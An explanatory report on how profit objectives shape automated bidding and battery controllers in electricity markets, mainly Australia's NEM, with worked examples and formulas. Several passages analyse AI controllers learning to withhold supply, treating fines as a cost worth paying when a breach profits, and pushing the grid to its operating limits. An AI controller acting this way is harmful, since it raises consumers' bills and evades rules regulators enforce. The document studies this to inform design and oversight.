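# How profit-maximising objectives shape AI controllers in regulated electricity systems

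## How electricity is traded and regulated, and which decisions software makes

In many countries, companies that own power plants and batteries sell their electricity in a wholesale market, and software now writes and submits many of their offers. This software is one type of controller, a program that decides, with little or no human intervention, how a power asset operates or what its owner offers to the market. Every controller has an objective, which is the quantity its designers built or trained it to maximise. For a battery owner's controller, this is usually the battery's profit over a day or so. Market rules limit how the owner may earn that profit, and a regulator watches for breaches. Whether consumers gain or lose from such software depends largely on when the most profitable offer also keeps electricity cheap.

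Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM) is a useful case because its rules are easy to explain and its public bodies publish a lot about automated bidding. It covers the east and south of the country and is divided into five regions. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the market's rules, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the market from minute to minute, and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) monitors conduct and enforces the rules.

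### How the last accepted offer sets the price

A power grid itself stores almost no electricity, so generators must supply as much as consumers use at every moment. The grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second (50 in Australia), shows whether the two match. When consumption exceeds supply, the spinning machines in power stations slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage, and a blackout can follow.

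In the NEM, AEMO decides every five minutes which plants run. Owners submit offers to supply quantities of electricity at stated prices. The AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) describes how AEMO accepts the cheapest offers first and works upwards until it has enough to meet demand. AEMO then sends each plant or battery its dispatch, the instruction on how much to produce or consume. The offer from the last plant needed sets the market clearing price, and every plant that runs receives that price, whatever its own offer was.

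A hypothetical market has four plants and a demand of 800 megawatts (MW). The market quotes prices per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy a plant produces by running at one megawatt for an hour. Each owner offers its whole capacity at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more MWh.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Cost and offer ($ per MWh) | Sales (MW) | Earnings above marginal cost ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
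| Wind farm | 300 | 0 | 300 | 36,000 |
| Coal plant | 400 | 40 | 400 | 32,000 |
| Gas plant A | 200 | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| Gas plant B | 200 | 130 | 0 | 0 |

Gas plant A supplies the last 100 MW, so the price is $120 for everyone. The wind farm and the coal plant earn far more than their running costs, and the difference has to cover the cost of building them.

In a 2024 paper on algorithmic collusion, staff at the AEMC gave the usual reason for owners to offer at cost. An owner that offers at its lowest acceptable price still receives the clearing price when that is higher, so it loses nothing by offering low. An owner that asks for more may miss a sale. If gas plant A asks for $150, gas plant B supplies the 100 MW at $130, and plant A misses out on the $1,000 an hour it could have made at $130.

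The AEMC staff said this argument holds only if the owner can neither predict its rivals' offers nor collude with them. This condition matters a good deal once software writes the offers. Suppose plant A's controller correctly forecasts that plant B will ask for $130. Plant A can then ask for $129, keep its sale and earn $900 an hour where it previously earned nothing. Better forecasting helps an owner run its plant at the right times, but it also reduces the uncertainty that makes offering at cost the best policy.

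### What happens when a power line is full

In the example so far, power could flow anywhere. In this version, the wind farm, the coal plant and 300 MW of the demand are in the north, and both gas plants and the other 500 MW of demand are in the south. A single line connects the two areas and carries at most 250 MW.

The northern plants now supply 550 MW, enough to meet northern demand and fill the line to the south. The coal plant is the last one needed in the north, so the price there drops to $40. The south still lacks 250 MW. Gas plant A provides 200 MW and gas plant B the remaining 50 MW, and the southern price rises to $130. The market has split in two, and 150 MW of cheap coal capacity stands idle while a more expensive gas plant runs.

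In practice, the AER found that prices across the mainland regions of the NEM matched only 32% of the time in 2025, down from 40% in 2023. The lines between regions, called interconnectors, have limits that change with outages and with conditions elsewhere on the network. The interconnector from Victoria to New South Wales has a nominal capacity of up to 1,700 MW, but in January 2025 it carried an average of 150 MW when it was at its limit in that direction. Judging whether a plant faced competition at a given moment therefore requires knowing which lines were at their limits.

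### Trade before, beside and after the spot market

In many electricity markets, companies trade the same hour of power several times. In a day-ahead market, an auction fixes prices and quantities for each period of the following day. Intraday trading lets companies correct those positions as forecasts of wind, sun and demand change. In the last step, balancing, the grid operator pays plants and consumers to raise or lower their output or use close to delivery. European countries generally have all three. The NEM has no binding day-ahead sale. Owners submit offers the day before, but only the five-minute dispatch creates a sale and a price.

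Frequency services are a separate product. A battery or plant is paid to stand ready to raise or lower its output, or to make constant small corrections. The NEM has ten such services, some of which require a response within one second. They usually cost little because providers anywhere in the market can compete. When a region is cut off, or at risk of it, only local providers can supply these services. The AER reported that during an interconnector outage between July and September 2025, a single one-second service in South Australia cost $47 million, out of $73 million for all ten services across the market.

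Because spot prices can range from −$1,000 to $23,200 per MWh, most generators and retailers also sign hedge contracts, which fix the price of some quantity in advance. Under a futures contract at $80 per MWh, the seller pays the buyer $40 for each MWh when the spot price is $120, and receives $40 when the spot price is $40. A cap works like insurance, in that the buyer pays a premium and the seller covers the part of the spot price above an agreed level, often $300.

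Contracts change an owner's incentives in the spot market. If the coal plant in the example has sold 400 MW of futures at $80, it nets $80 whatever the spot price, so it gains nothing from a price spike. The AEMC staff concluded that contracts on balance weaken the reward for pushing prices up, though less so over time, as old contracts expire and new ones reflect the higher prices. The AER adds that, in theory, an owner may accept temporary losses in the spot market if high spot prices let it sell its next contracts for more.

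### Offers and rebids in Australia

An offer in the NEM lists ten prices and a quantity at each. AEMO's *Spot Market Operations Timetable* (2025) sets the deadline for offers at 12:30 pm on the day before the trading day, which runs from 4 am to 4 am. After the deadline the prices are fixed, but until dispatch the owner can still rebid, which means moving megawatts from one price band to another.

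For example, a 100 MW battery's ladder might include steps at $150, $300 and $1,000. At the deadline, its auto-bidder (a controller that writes and submits market offers) offers all 100 MW for the early evening at $150. At 5 pm a new forecast shows a price of $900 at 7 pm. The battery can sell its stored energy only once, so selling at 5 pm would now mean forgoing higher revenue later, which economists call an opportunity cost. The auto-bidder therefore moves the 5 pm quantity up to the $1,000 step to save the energy for 7 pm. It could also make the same move to raise the 5 pm price for other plants under the same ownership, and an observer could not tell from the rebid alone which reason applied.

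Owners must give a brief, verifiable and specific reason for each rebid, along with the time of the event that prompted it, and must rebid as soon as practicable after learning of that event. False or misleading rebids are illegal. Owners still have plenty of latitude, however, because, as the AEMC staff pointed out, they may rebid on any expectation they genuinely hold, even an unlikely or unreasonable one.

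According to AEMO's *Five Minute Settlements*, payments have been based on five-minute prices since 1 October 2021. Before that, AEMO averaged six dispatch prices and paid everyone the half-hour average. In an example from an older AEMC fact sheet, *How the spot market works*, prices of $40, $80, $80, $100, $100 and $80 average $80. A battery that ran only in the two $100 intervals would have received $80. Since the change, owners have had 288 prices a day to respond to, far more than a human trader can comfortably follow, and automated rebidding has become much more common.

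### Whose money is at stake

Auto-bidders, the market operator's dispatch program and a network company's systems may use similar mathematics, but they serve different parties, so an argument about one does not carry over to the others.

An auto-bidder bids on behalf of a market participant, and its objective is profit. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding broadly enough to include a simple set of fixed rules, as long as the software decides at least one feature of the bid, such as its timing, price or quantity. The AEMC staff described a more elaborate product, Mosaic, sold by the storage company Fluence. It uses machine learning to forecast energy and frequency-service prices from thousands of variables, then calculates the best offers across all those markets, from the next interval to the next day, and produces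 the bid files. The owner is responsible for any breach of the rules, whether a trader or a program wrote the bid, and the software's supplier can also be liable. The AEMC staff had heard anecdotally that some companies with auto-bidders left no trader on duty overnight, which the staff described as a breach of the rules.

The dispatch program works for the market operator. AEMO's version, the NEM Dispatch Engine, looks for the cheapest combination of energy and frequency-service bids that meets all requirements, as AEMO's *FCAS model in NEMDE* explains. Stripped to its core, for energy alone in one area, the calculation is:

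minimise p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ, subject to q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = D and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ Qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price that plant i offers, qᵢ the quantity it has to produce, Qᵢ the quantity it offers and D the demand. The real program also includes limits on lines and on how fast plants can change output, and constraints that keep the system secure.

The prices in this formula are offers, and the program has no data on true costs. If the coal plant's offer in the four-plant example were $125 instead of $40, the program would run gas plant A at its full 200 MW and cut coal to 300 MW, raising the actual cost of production from $28,000 to $36,000 an hour. The program would still have found the cheapest combination of offers, so it does not protect against inflated offers even when it works perfectly.

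Customers cannot choose between rival networks, so a regulator sets the revenue of the company that owns the lines. The company therefore earns nothing directly from a high spot price when its software plans maintenance or switches equipment. But fixed revenue gives it a reason to save money at the expense of service, which the AER tries to offset with an incentive scheme. One part of the scheme rewarded companies for scheduling outages to disturb the market as little as possible. The AER found that this part did not work as intended, suspended it in April 2025, and was still looking for a replacement in August 2026.

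Most of the evidence about profit-seeking software in electricity concerns auto-bidders. It covers dispatch programs mainly as the mechanism that turns auto-bidders' offers into prices, and it hardly covers network systems.

### Market power, withholding and tacit collusion

Market power is the ability to move the price profitably by changing one's own offers. One way to move the price is physical withholding, which means not offering capacity that is available, but this is not always profitable. In the earlier example of four plants with no limit on the line, if the coal plant's owner declares 150 MW unavailable although the plant could run, gas plant B has to start and the price rises from $120 to $130. But the coal plant then sells only 250 MW, and its earnings above costs fall from $32,000 to $22,500 an hour.

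Economic withholding means offering the capacity at a price well above its cost, so that it goes unused or raises the price. In the same market, the other three plants have 700 MW between them and demand is 800 MW. The coal plant's owner is therefore a pivotal supplier, meaning the market cannot meet demand without it. The owner could ask $23,200 per megawatt-hour and still sell 100 MW, earning about $2.3 million an hour above cost.

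Whether a supplier is pivotal depends partly on the time of day. The AER found that in 2024–25 the Queensland market needed some output from its largest supplier 70% of the time at 6:30 pm and 1% at noon. Full transmission lines can also make a supplier pivotal. In the divided version of the example, the south needs output from both gas plants, though neither was pivotal when power could flow freely.

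Recognising economic withholding requires some idea of the seller's costs. For a gas plant, fuel prices give a reasonable estimate. A battery's cost is mostly opportunity cost, which depends on what its owner expected at the time, so the AER decided against using a cost benchmark for batteries. The AER describes economic withholding as potentially inefficient but not necessarily unlawful, and under the National Electricity Law a market can count as effectively competitive even if some participants have substantial market power from time to time. High prices during real scarcity are meant to attract new plants.

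Tacit collusion requires several companies, which keep prices high by responding to one another without any agreement. In an example from AEMC staff, every generator holds back a tenth of the quantity in its seven cheapest bands, and the price rises for all of them. Each generator risks only a small part of its sales if the others don't follow. The staff thought the NEM was susceptible because every megawatt-hour is alike, new plants are slow and costly to build, consumers barely react to the spot price, and the same companies compete in every interval. The companies can also study each other closely because AEMO publishes everyone's bids at the start of the next trading day.

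## How a commercial objective and its limits are written into a controller

Before software can maximise a battery's profit, a designer has to give it a way to compare possible actions. The designer can write profit as a formula for an optimiser to maximise, or train a program by rewarding profitable actions. More recently, researchers have given language models their goal in ordinary words. In each case, the designer also has to decide what counts as profit and what the software must never do.

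### Forecast and optimise

This method starts with a forecast of prices. An optimiser then looks for the schedule of charging and discharging that would earn the most if the forecast were right. In a simple form the calculation is:

maximise the sum over all periods t of pₜ(dₜ − cₜ) − w·dₜ

subject to 0 ≤ dₜ ≤ P, 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ P, sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η·cₜ − dₜ and 0 ≤ sₜ ≤ E

Here pₜ is the forecast price, dₜ is the energy the battery sells, cₜ is the energy it buys, and w is the cost of wear per MWh sold. P is the most energy the battery can move in one period, sₜ is the energy it has stored, E is its storage capacity, and η is its efficiency, the share of purchased energy that it can sell again.

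Take a battery with a power of 100 MW, a capacity of 200 MWh and an efficiency of 85%. It buys 200 MWh at $20 and later sells 170 MWh at $120. With $10 of wear per MWh sold, the profit is:

$20,400 − $4,000 − $1,700 = $14,700

At its power limit, the battery needs two hours to buy this much, so the optimiser has to find two cheap hours. It also has to ignore small price differences, because losses raise the cost of each MWh sold from $20 to about $23.50 and wear adds $10. The cycle is profitable only if the selling price is above roughly $33.50.

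*Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* (Xia, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) presents a much fuller objective for batteries in Great Britain. It adds revenue from six frequency services to revenue from energy trading, then subtracts the cost of ageing caused by use and by the passage of time. The optimiser plans two days ahead but carries out only the first day of the plan, then updates the battery's condition and solves the problem again. In simulations with real market data, accounting for ageing raised revenue over the battery's life by up to 32%.

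A controller whose objective omits battery wear can lose money even when the optimiser solves it perfectly. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, simulated a 2.5 MW battery with New York prices from 2020, counting $10 of wear for every MWh charged or discharged. An optimiser that used only prices lost about $400 per two-week window in February and March, and $686 in the following months, when the gap between high and low prices had narrowed. With the same forecasts, an optimiser that included wear earned $37 and $23 per window in those periods.

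The wear figure is partly a judgement. Chen and colleagues call theirs a proxy, and a Swiss study discussed below uses €36.50 per MWh discharged. *Advances in Battery Energy Storage Management* (2026) multiplies wear by a weight for how much the owner values a long battery life. Doubling the weight in the example above would raise the lowest worthwhile selling price to about $43.50, so the battery would offer less energy at moderate prices. A regulator would need technical data to judge whether the wear figure was genuine.

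### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer defines the state (the information available at each step), the possible actions, the reward, and a discount factor that sets how much weight future rewards get.

Di Persio, Garbelli and Giordano (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bidding Strategy Optimization in Day-Ahead Energy Market*, describe a fairly simple bidder for the Italian market. Its state is the last seven days of hourly prices (168 numbers) plus the producer's costs and capacities. Its action is an offer with three steps, each with a price and a quantity. Its reward is the revenue from the accepted steps minus the cost of producing the power.

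This reward pays each accepted step its offer price, although the market sets a single clearing price, so the software gains by raising its offers towards the price it expects. The clearing price comes from past data and stays the same whatever the software offers, so a bidder trained this way can't discover market power, however large its plant is.

In ASSUME, a toolkit for simulating electricity markets, offers do help to set the price. Its tutorial shows how to build a learning bidder for a power plant. The state includes forecasts of prices and demand, past prices, and the plant's current output and marginal cost. The action is a number between −1 and 1, which the toolkit multiplies by a maximum bid price. Once the market has cleared, the toolkit calculates:

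profit = q × (p − c) × h

regret = (Q − q) × (p − c) × h, or zero if this is negative

reward = profit − k × regret

The plant has sold q megawatts of its capacity Q for h hours at price p, and its true marginal cost is c. Regret is the income the plant appears to have missed on its unsold capacity. The tutorial sets k at 0.1 if the plant runs above its minimum output and at 0.5 otherwise, and scales the result to keep training stable. If the score were based on profit alone, a plant that offered at too high a price and sold nothing would score zero, the same as a plant that was right to stay idle.

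Regret also lowers the score for withholding, but perhaps not enough to deter it. In the first section's example, the coal plant could ask $23,200 per MWh, sell 100 MW and earn about $2.32 million an hour. Its 300 MW of unsold capacity would produce a regret of $6.95 million, and a k of 0.1 would take $0.69 million off the score. The remaining $1.62 million is still far more than the $32,000 from offering at cost. With a k of 0.5, the score would be negative. The tutorial presents k as a way to discourage idle plants, but its value can also determine whether the software learns to withhold.

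The discount factor needs similar care. Chen and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning controller, with a factor of 0.99 and hourly steps, so a dollar earned a day later counts as 79 cents. If a designer kept 0.99 but switched to five-minute steps, the same dollar would count as less than 6 cents, and the objective would give little value to energy saved for the next day.

### An aim given in words

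*Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction* (Li, Kim and Chen, 2026) used a language model to run a simulated home battery for 20 days. Each day the model could buy 1 kWh, sell 1 kWh or do nothing. The battery held up to 10 kWh, and the price was $5 or $10 per kWh with equal probability. Energy left at the end was worth nothing. During a blackout on day 10, the household could use everything in the battery.

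The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its instructions described the experiment and one of three personalities (Thinker, Realist or Feeler). In half the set-ups, the instructions also included example decisions from a stronger model, o1-preview, that had gone through a blackout. The researchers ran each personality 40 times.

Without the examples, the model usually ended with little stored energy, which is optimal under a pure profit objective. With them, the Realist and Feeler versions kept more in reserve after the blackout and gave up some short-term profit. All three versions also learned to empty the battery during the blackout. But the transfer was imprecise. For the Feeler, o1-preview kept more energy and earned less after a blackout, while GPT-5-mini tended slightly the other way.

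An owner using the formula could get a similar result by requiring at least 3 kWh to be stored at all times, and would know the exact rule. The examples had a comparable effect, but nobody specified how large the reserve should be or how much profit to give up for it. An owner can only find that out by running the model many times.

Li and colleagues also had language models bid against each other for access to the grid. Some instructions gave only the auction rules, and others also told the models to aim for profit, either in the next round or at the end. Models told to aim for next-round profit bid close to the amounts given by the standard formula for that aim. Models given only the rules bid the highest, and sometimes kept raising their bids after their rivals had dropped out. Their written notes showed that they had taken winning as the goal.

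### What counts as profit, and over what period

An objective can cover a single battery or all of its owner's plants. If it covers them all, the controller adds up their earnings, so it may hold back the battery's output when the resulting higher price would earn the other plants more than the battery loses.

It is harder to decide how to include hedge contracts in the controller. Suppose a battery's owner has sold a 100 MW cap at $300/MWh and the spot price reaches $900/MWh. The owner then owes the buyer $60,000 an hour, whether or not the battery is running. If the controller treats prices as given and maximises average profit, including this payment doesn't change the schedule it chooses, because the payment is the same under every schedule.

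The contract matters once the software accounts for its own effect on the price. A cap covering the battery's whole output removes any gain from pushing the price above $300, so a controller that leaves out the cap would overestimate the benefit of raising the price. The contract also matters to an owner who wants to avoid large losses. A full battery would earn $90,000 in that hour and more than cover the payment, so a controller designed for such an owner keeps energy stored for price spikes.

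Designers can make a controller cautious by adding a risk term, which lowers the score when outcomes vary widely or the worst ones are very bad. For example, suppose a battery can sell now at $150 or wait for an evening price that has a 10% chance of being $1,500 and will otherwise be $50. Waiting earns $195 on average, so a controller without a risk term waits, while one that gives enough weight to bad outcomes sells now. On nine evenings out of ten, the controller that waits will sell at $50 after passing up $150, which can look like withholding to an outside observer.

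A controller's behaviour also depends on its planning period. If it plans only as far as 6 pm, it will sell everything by then, even if the price at 7 pm is likely to be $900, because the formula gives no value to energy left at the end. A longer planning period relies on less accurate forecasts. de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, found that the best planning period becomes shorter as forecasts become less certain. They note that many industry studies adopt 24 hours without justifying it in detail. Using 24 hours may do little harm for batteries that can fill and empty within a few hours, because distant prices hardly affect what they should do now.

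The owner's discount rate has a comparable effect over the battery's whole life. Xia and colleagues found that a high rate, which makes distant income less valuable, favours working the battery hard from the start, while a low rate favours a schedule that limits both kinds of ageing.

### What an outside optimiser earns

Many battery owners leave the trading to another company. Energy Magazine's *Genex and Tesla's world first big battery deal* describes leasing a battery to an outside operator as common in Australia and gives five examples. In practice, the operator's contract becomes part of the controller's objective, because it determines which revenue the operator has a reason to pursue.

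The deal for the 50 MW/100 MWh Bouldercombe battery in Queensland follows a common structure. According to Genex Power's *Signs Offtake Agreement with Tesla for Bouldercombe* (2021), the owner receives a fixed payment plus a share of market revenue for eight years. Tesla operates the battery with its Autobidder software "to maximise revenues in each given year". PFI's *Tesla in revenue guarantee for Bouldercombe battery* explains that Tesla guarantees a minimum revenue over those eight years and pays nothing under the guarantee if market revenue exceeds that minimum. Genex director Simon Kidston told RenewEconomy that both companies wanted as much revenue as possible from the plant, whereas some big utilities must consider a whole portfolio.

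The owner and the optimiser may still have different interests over wear. Suppose an optimiser receives 10% of trading revenue after energy costs, and the 200 MWh battery from the earlier example buys at $20 and sells at $30. The trade brings in $1,100, of which the optimiser gets $110. Wear costs $1,700, so the owner would be better off leaving the battery idle. An owner can prevent this by limiting the number of cycles or deducting wear before the companies split the revenue. At Bouldercombe, Tesla also supplied the battery, so it may have its own reasons to avoid excessive wear.

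A guaranteed revenue floor can lead a battery's owner and its optimiser to prefer different levels of risk. An optimiser might guarantee the owner $10 million a year and keep 30% of anything above that. Under a strategy with an even chance of earning $12 million or $8 million, the optimiser would either gain $600,000 or pay out $2 million, an average loss of $700,000. The owner would either gain $1.4 million above the floor or lose nothing. The owner would therefore choose this strategy and the optimiser would prefer a steady $10 million, although both could truthfully say they want high revenue.

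An optimiser paid a fixed fee earns the same whatever the battery does. It has less reason to wear the battery out or push the limits of the market rules for a little extra revenue. It also has less reason to improve its forecasts, though wanting to keep the customer still gives it some.

### Hard limits

The simplest way to impose a limit is to exclude every plan that breaks it. The power and storage limits in the battery formula work this way, so the optimiser never plans to sell energy the battery doesn't have, whatever the price. Some market rules can be written the same way. Britain's grid operator requires a battery that sells frequency services to keep enough energy available to deliver them. If it sells 50 MW of a service that may have to run for an hour, it must start with 50 MWh available. Xia and colleagues include this rule as a hard limit, along with the operator's requirements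 for restoring the energy afterwards.

In reinforcement learning, a designer can get the same effect with a mask, which removes impossible actions before the program chooses. Chen and colleagues' program chooses among 21 levels of charging and discharging, and their mask blocks any level that would overfill the battery, drain it too far or change its power too quickly.

A hard limit only works if the measurements behind it are right. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (Brändle and Hug, 2026) studies a common battery type whose charge is difficult to measure because its voltage barely changes over most of its range. Errors can reach 20% of capacity or more. Suppose a 10 MWh battery is committed to supplying 8 MW of reserve for up to half an hour, which takes 4 MWh. If its reading is 5 MWh but it really holds 3 MWh, the plan satisfies every limit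 in the program, but the battery can't deliver the full reserve. Of the safety margins tested, the best one shrank when the battery was nearly full or nearly empty, where readings are more accurate, and the optimiser sometimes steered the battery there for that reason.

Software can operate right up to its limits even when they are set correctly, and the most profitable plan often does. AEMC staff warned that self-learning bidders might increase profits by pushing the power system to the edges of its operating range. Each battery could stay within its own limits while together they left the grid with less room for error.

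### Penalties

A designer can instead allow breaches and subtract something from the score for each one. In reinforcement learning this usually starts from a constrained problem, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, set out for a collection of simulated power-system tasks. With one limit it reads:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

π is the policy, the rule by which the software picks an action in each state. J is the total reward it can expect, C the total amount of breaches it can expect, and b the amount the designer allows. The Lagrangian combines the two into one score:

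L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ acts as a price on breaches. If the policy averages 3 MWh of line overload a day, the allowance is 1 MWh a day and λ is $5,000 per MWh, the score drops by $10,000. Training raises λ when breaches exceed the allowance and lowers it when they fall below it, while the policy adapts to the current price.

Pan and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid operator that runs 54 generators and tries to keep costs down. Without penalties, the policy cost £1.58 million a day but overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations and left too little reserve in 7%. With adaptive penalties, the reserve shortfalls disappeared and overloads fell to 6%, but the cost rose to £3.50 million. Overloads rose to 9% when the researchers increased demand by 15%, and to 16% when they cut line capacity by 15%.

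These penalties greatly reduced breaches but did not rule them out. The formula limits average breaches, so a policy can satisfy it and still commit breaches on some days. Pan and colleagues distinguish this from a stricter condition that the probability of any breach be zero. Laws against misleading bids are closer to the stricter condition because they contain no monthly allowance for violations. In the separate task where generating companies bid for profit, the benchmark records line overloads but leaves them out of the companies' reward.

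A fixed penalty can fail more simply, when the expected fine is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a bid that breaks a rule would gain $50,000 and carries a 2% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $20,000, so a controller that subtracts it still values the breach at $30,000 and will choose it. The chance of a fine would have to exceed 5% to make the breach unprofitable. Software that learned only from experience would commit an average of 49 breaches before the one that drew its first fine. An outside optimiser with a 10% revenue share would collect $5,000 from each breach, and if the owner alone had to pay the fine, the optimiser would have no fine to subtract.

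Designers can avoid this by setting penalties without regard to the actual cost of a breach. Brändle and Hug use €10,000 per MWh for missing an energy schedule and €100,000 per MWh for failing to provide reserve, in a market where they assume reserve earns €16 per MW per hour. They chose these figures to make the optimiser prioritise reserve, and calculated the battery's actual earnings separately. Penalties this large work almost like hard limits. But if an owner enters a $1 million penalty for breaking a market rule, the software will still break the rule when doing so gains $1.2 million.

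### Filters on outgoing decisions

A filter checks each decision before it takes effect, without changing the objective. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes one for a grid controller. The filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. The learned policy itself takes no account of safety, so the filter is easy to inspect and change separately. However, a one-step simulation can miss problems that take several steps to develop.

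Chen and colleagues counted how often a filter had to correct their battery controller. Without the mask, the controller proposed an impossible action about 2,260 times in 6,720 hourly decisions. The filter corrected every one, so good behaviour at the output was little evidence of what the policy had attempted. When they removed the filter as well, the battery changed its power too quickly about 23 times.

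Filters can also interfere with training. According to *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025), a network that always has its mistakes corrected comes to depend on the correction and never learns to respect the limits. But a network trained with penalties alone breaks limits while it is still learning. The paper proposes relying on the filter at first and gradually relying more on what the network has learned.

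For an auto-bidder, a filter can check that an offer stays within the market's price limits and doesn't exceed the available capacity. In Australia it could also block any rebid that lacks a reason. To check whether the stated reason is true, the filter would need a record of what made the software change its offer, which the bid doesn't contain.

### What suppliers publish about their products

Public descriptions of commercial auto-bidders mostly fit the forecast-and-optimise pattern. Tensor Energy's *Battery optimization*, which documents a Japanese product, lists cycle costs, charge limits and grid losses among the software's inputs. These closely match the terms in the battery formula. The software also counts a Japanese renewable-energy subsidy as income. It trades in the day-ahead and balancing markets and controls the battery directly.

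Tesla's *Autobidder* page says the product uses forecasts of prices, demand and generation to bid and run batteries, while engineers monitor performance. Tesla reports more than 30 projects with over 8 GWh of storage, and offers owners a guaranteed minimum revenue plus a share of the upside. Another version of the page mentions portfolio optimisation and says owners can adjust the strategy to their business aims and appetite for risk. Tesla describes the wider software family as combining machine learning, forecasting, optimisation and real-time control to maximise economic value.

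These descriptions omit the formulas, including the weight on risk and whether hedge contracts count. They also omit how the software handles market rules and the possibility of a fine, and whether the price forecasts include the effect of the battery's own offers. If the forecasts exclude that effect, the software takes prices as given, much as the Italian bidder did in training. If they include it, the software has the information needed to identify when holding back energy is profitable.

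## When maximising profit means withholding supply

When a battery's owner withholds energy, it loses the margin on that energy but earns a higher price on everything else it sells. A controller that can predict how its own offers move the price can compare the gain with the loss. Withholding increases profit when the gain is larger, so the most profitable use of a battery can depend on what else its owner sells.

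### One battery under two owners

Suppose a charged 100 MW battery can either discharge for an hour or hold its energy. The price will be $120 per MWh if it discharges and $150 if it doesn't. For now, assume the energy has no value after this hour, and ignore other plants' running costs.

An owner with only the battery earns $12,000 by discharging and nothing by holding, so it discharges. An owner that also runs 1,000 MW of other plant earns $132,000 by discharging and $150,000 by holding. Holding gives up the battery's $12,000 but raises the price by $30 per MWh, which adds $30,000 to the revenue from the owner's other plant. If buyers in the area use 5,000 MW and pay the spot price for all of it, their bill rises by $150,000, and most of that goes to rival generators.

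A controller whose objective covers the whole portfolio would therefore hold, even if nobody had told it to raise prices.

Withholding a battery's output also costs the owner little, because the owner can often sell the energy later. If the battery could sell 100 MWh an hour later at $100 per MWh instead of now at $120, waiting would cost $20 per MWh, or $2,000 in total, and the portfolio would come out $28,000 ahead. A coal plant with a marginal cost of $40 per MWh would give up $80 on every MWh it withheld.

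### The best markup

Economists generalise this comparison with residual demand, which is the demand that rivals leave unmet at each price. When the price rises, rivals supply more, so the firm sells less. If RD(p) is residual demand at price p and C(q) is the cost of producing q, the firm's profit is:

π(p) = p × RD(p) − C(RD(p))

Raising the price by $1 gains the firm $1 on each of the q MWh it still sells. It also costs the firm some sales. RD′(p) is the change in residual demand for each extra dollar, which is negative, so the lost sales are −RD′(p). On each of them the firm loses its margin, p − C′(q), where C′(q) is marginal cost. At the best price, the gain equals the loss:

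q = (p − C′(q)) × (−RD′(p))

Rearranging gives the best markup:

p − C′(q) = q / (−RD′(p))

In the battery example, withholding 100 MW raises the price by $30, so to raise it by $1 the firm must sell about 3.3 MWh less, which loses it $400 of revenue at a price of $120. The portfolio sells 1,100 MWh and gains $1,100 from the extra dollar, so withholding increases its profit. The standalone battery would gain only $100, so it earns the most by selling everything it has.

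Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, derived a version of this rule for the Texas market, where firms bid without knowing the exact demand or their rivals' contracts. If these unknowns shift residual demand without changing its slope, a firm can write a single offer curve that is optimal whatever their values. Texas traders told the researchers they knew when to mark up their offers but used different rules of thumb for how much. A controller could estimate the slope from rivals' past bids and calculate the markup for every interval.

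A profit-maximising firm has little reason to withhold supply when many rivals have spare capacity at similar costs, because even a small price rise would lose it a lot of sales. Its most profitable markup is then close to zero. *Comments of Texas Nodal Team (TNT) White Papers* (2004) makes this point, but adds that it is practically impossible to give every supplier that much competition at all times and places.

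When a pivotal supplier's rivals are producing all they can, a higher price brings no more supply from them. If consumers don't respond either, −RD′(p) is zero and the formula gives no finite markup, so only the market's price cap limits the price. A full power line also weakens competition, because plants on the far side can't deliver more power. If a full line removed half of the rivals' response in the battery example, holding would raise the price by $60 instead of $30 and earn the portfolio $180,000.

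*The Impact of Generator Market Power on the Electricity Hedge Market* (Hesamzadeh, Biggar and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from South Australia. On the very hot morning of 11 January 2010, the Torrens Island gas plant offered more than 900 MW below $300/MWh, and the spot price was $60 to $80. At about 12:30 pm, the lines bringing power into the region reached their limits. The plant's owner, AGL, moved about 400 MW to prices near the $10,000 cap, and the spot price stayed above $9,000 for most of the next six hours. When AGL moved the capacity back in the evening, the price returned to about $50.

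### When a battery is large enough by itself

A standalone battery can also gain by holding back part of its energy. Suppose the price starts at $150 and falls by 30 cents for each megawatt the battery sells, and energy is worth $100 later. A large battery that took prices as given would sell 167 MW, bringing the price down to $100. One that accounted for its own effect on the price would stop at 83 MW and receive $125. This agrees with earlier theory, reviewed in *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (2026), in which profit-maximising storage smooths prices less than a planner acting for society would.

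Holding back 17 MW would add only about $83 to the profit of the 100 MW battery in the example. The incentive is much stronger in the portfolio, because the higher price also applies to 1,000 MW of other output.

Many real batteries may have no influence over prices. *Decarbonising price formation* (2026) found that so many batteries set the price in Britain's balancing market that none could influence it alone. But an overall measure of concentration can miss particular hours or places in which one battery does affect the price. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) reports that batteries in Australia affect prices most when their capacity is close to the last offer needed to meet demand, which happens mainly at the evening peak.

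### How contracts reverse the incentive

If the owner has sold a quantity h in advance at a fixed price f, its profit becomes:

π = p(q − h) + fh − C(q)

The contract income fh is the same whatever the spot price, so only q − h is exposed to it. The best markup becomes:

p − C′(q) = (q − h) / (−RD′(p))

The table applies this to the battery example and leaves out fh, which doesn't affect the choice.

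| Owner's position | Discharge ($) | Hold ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery only | 12,000 | 0 |
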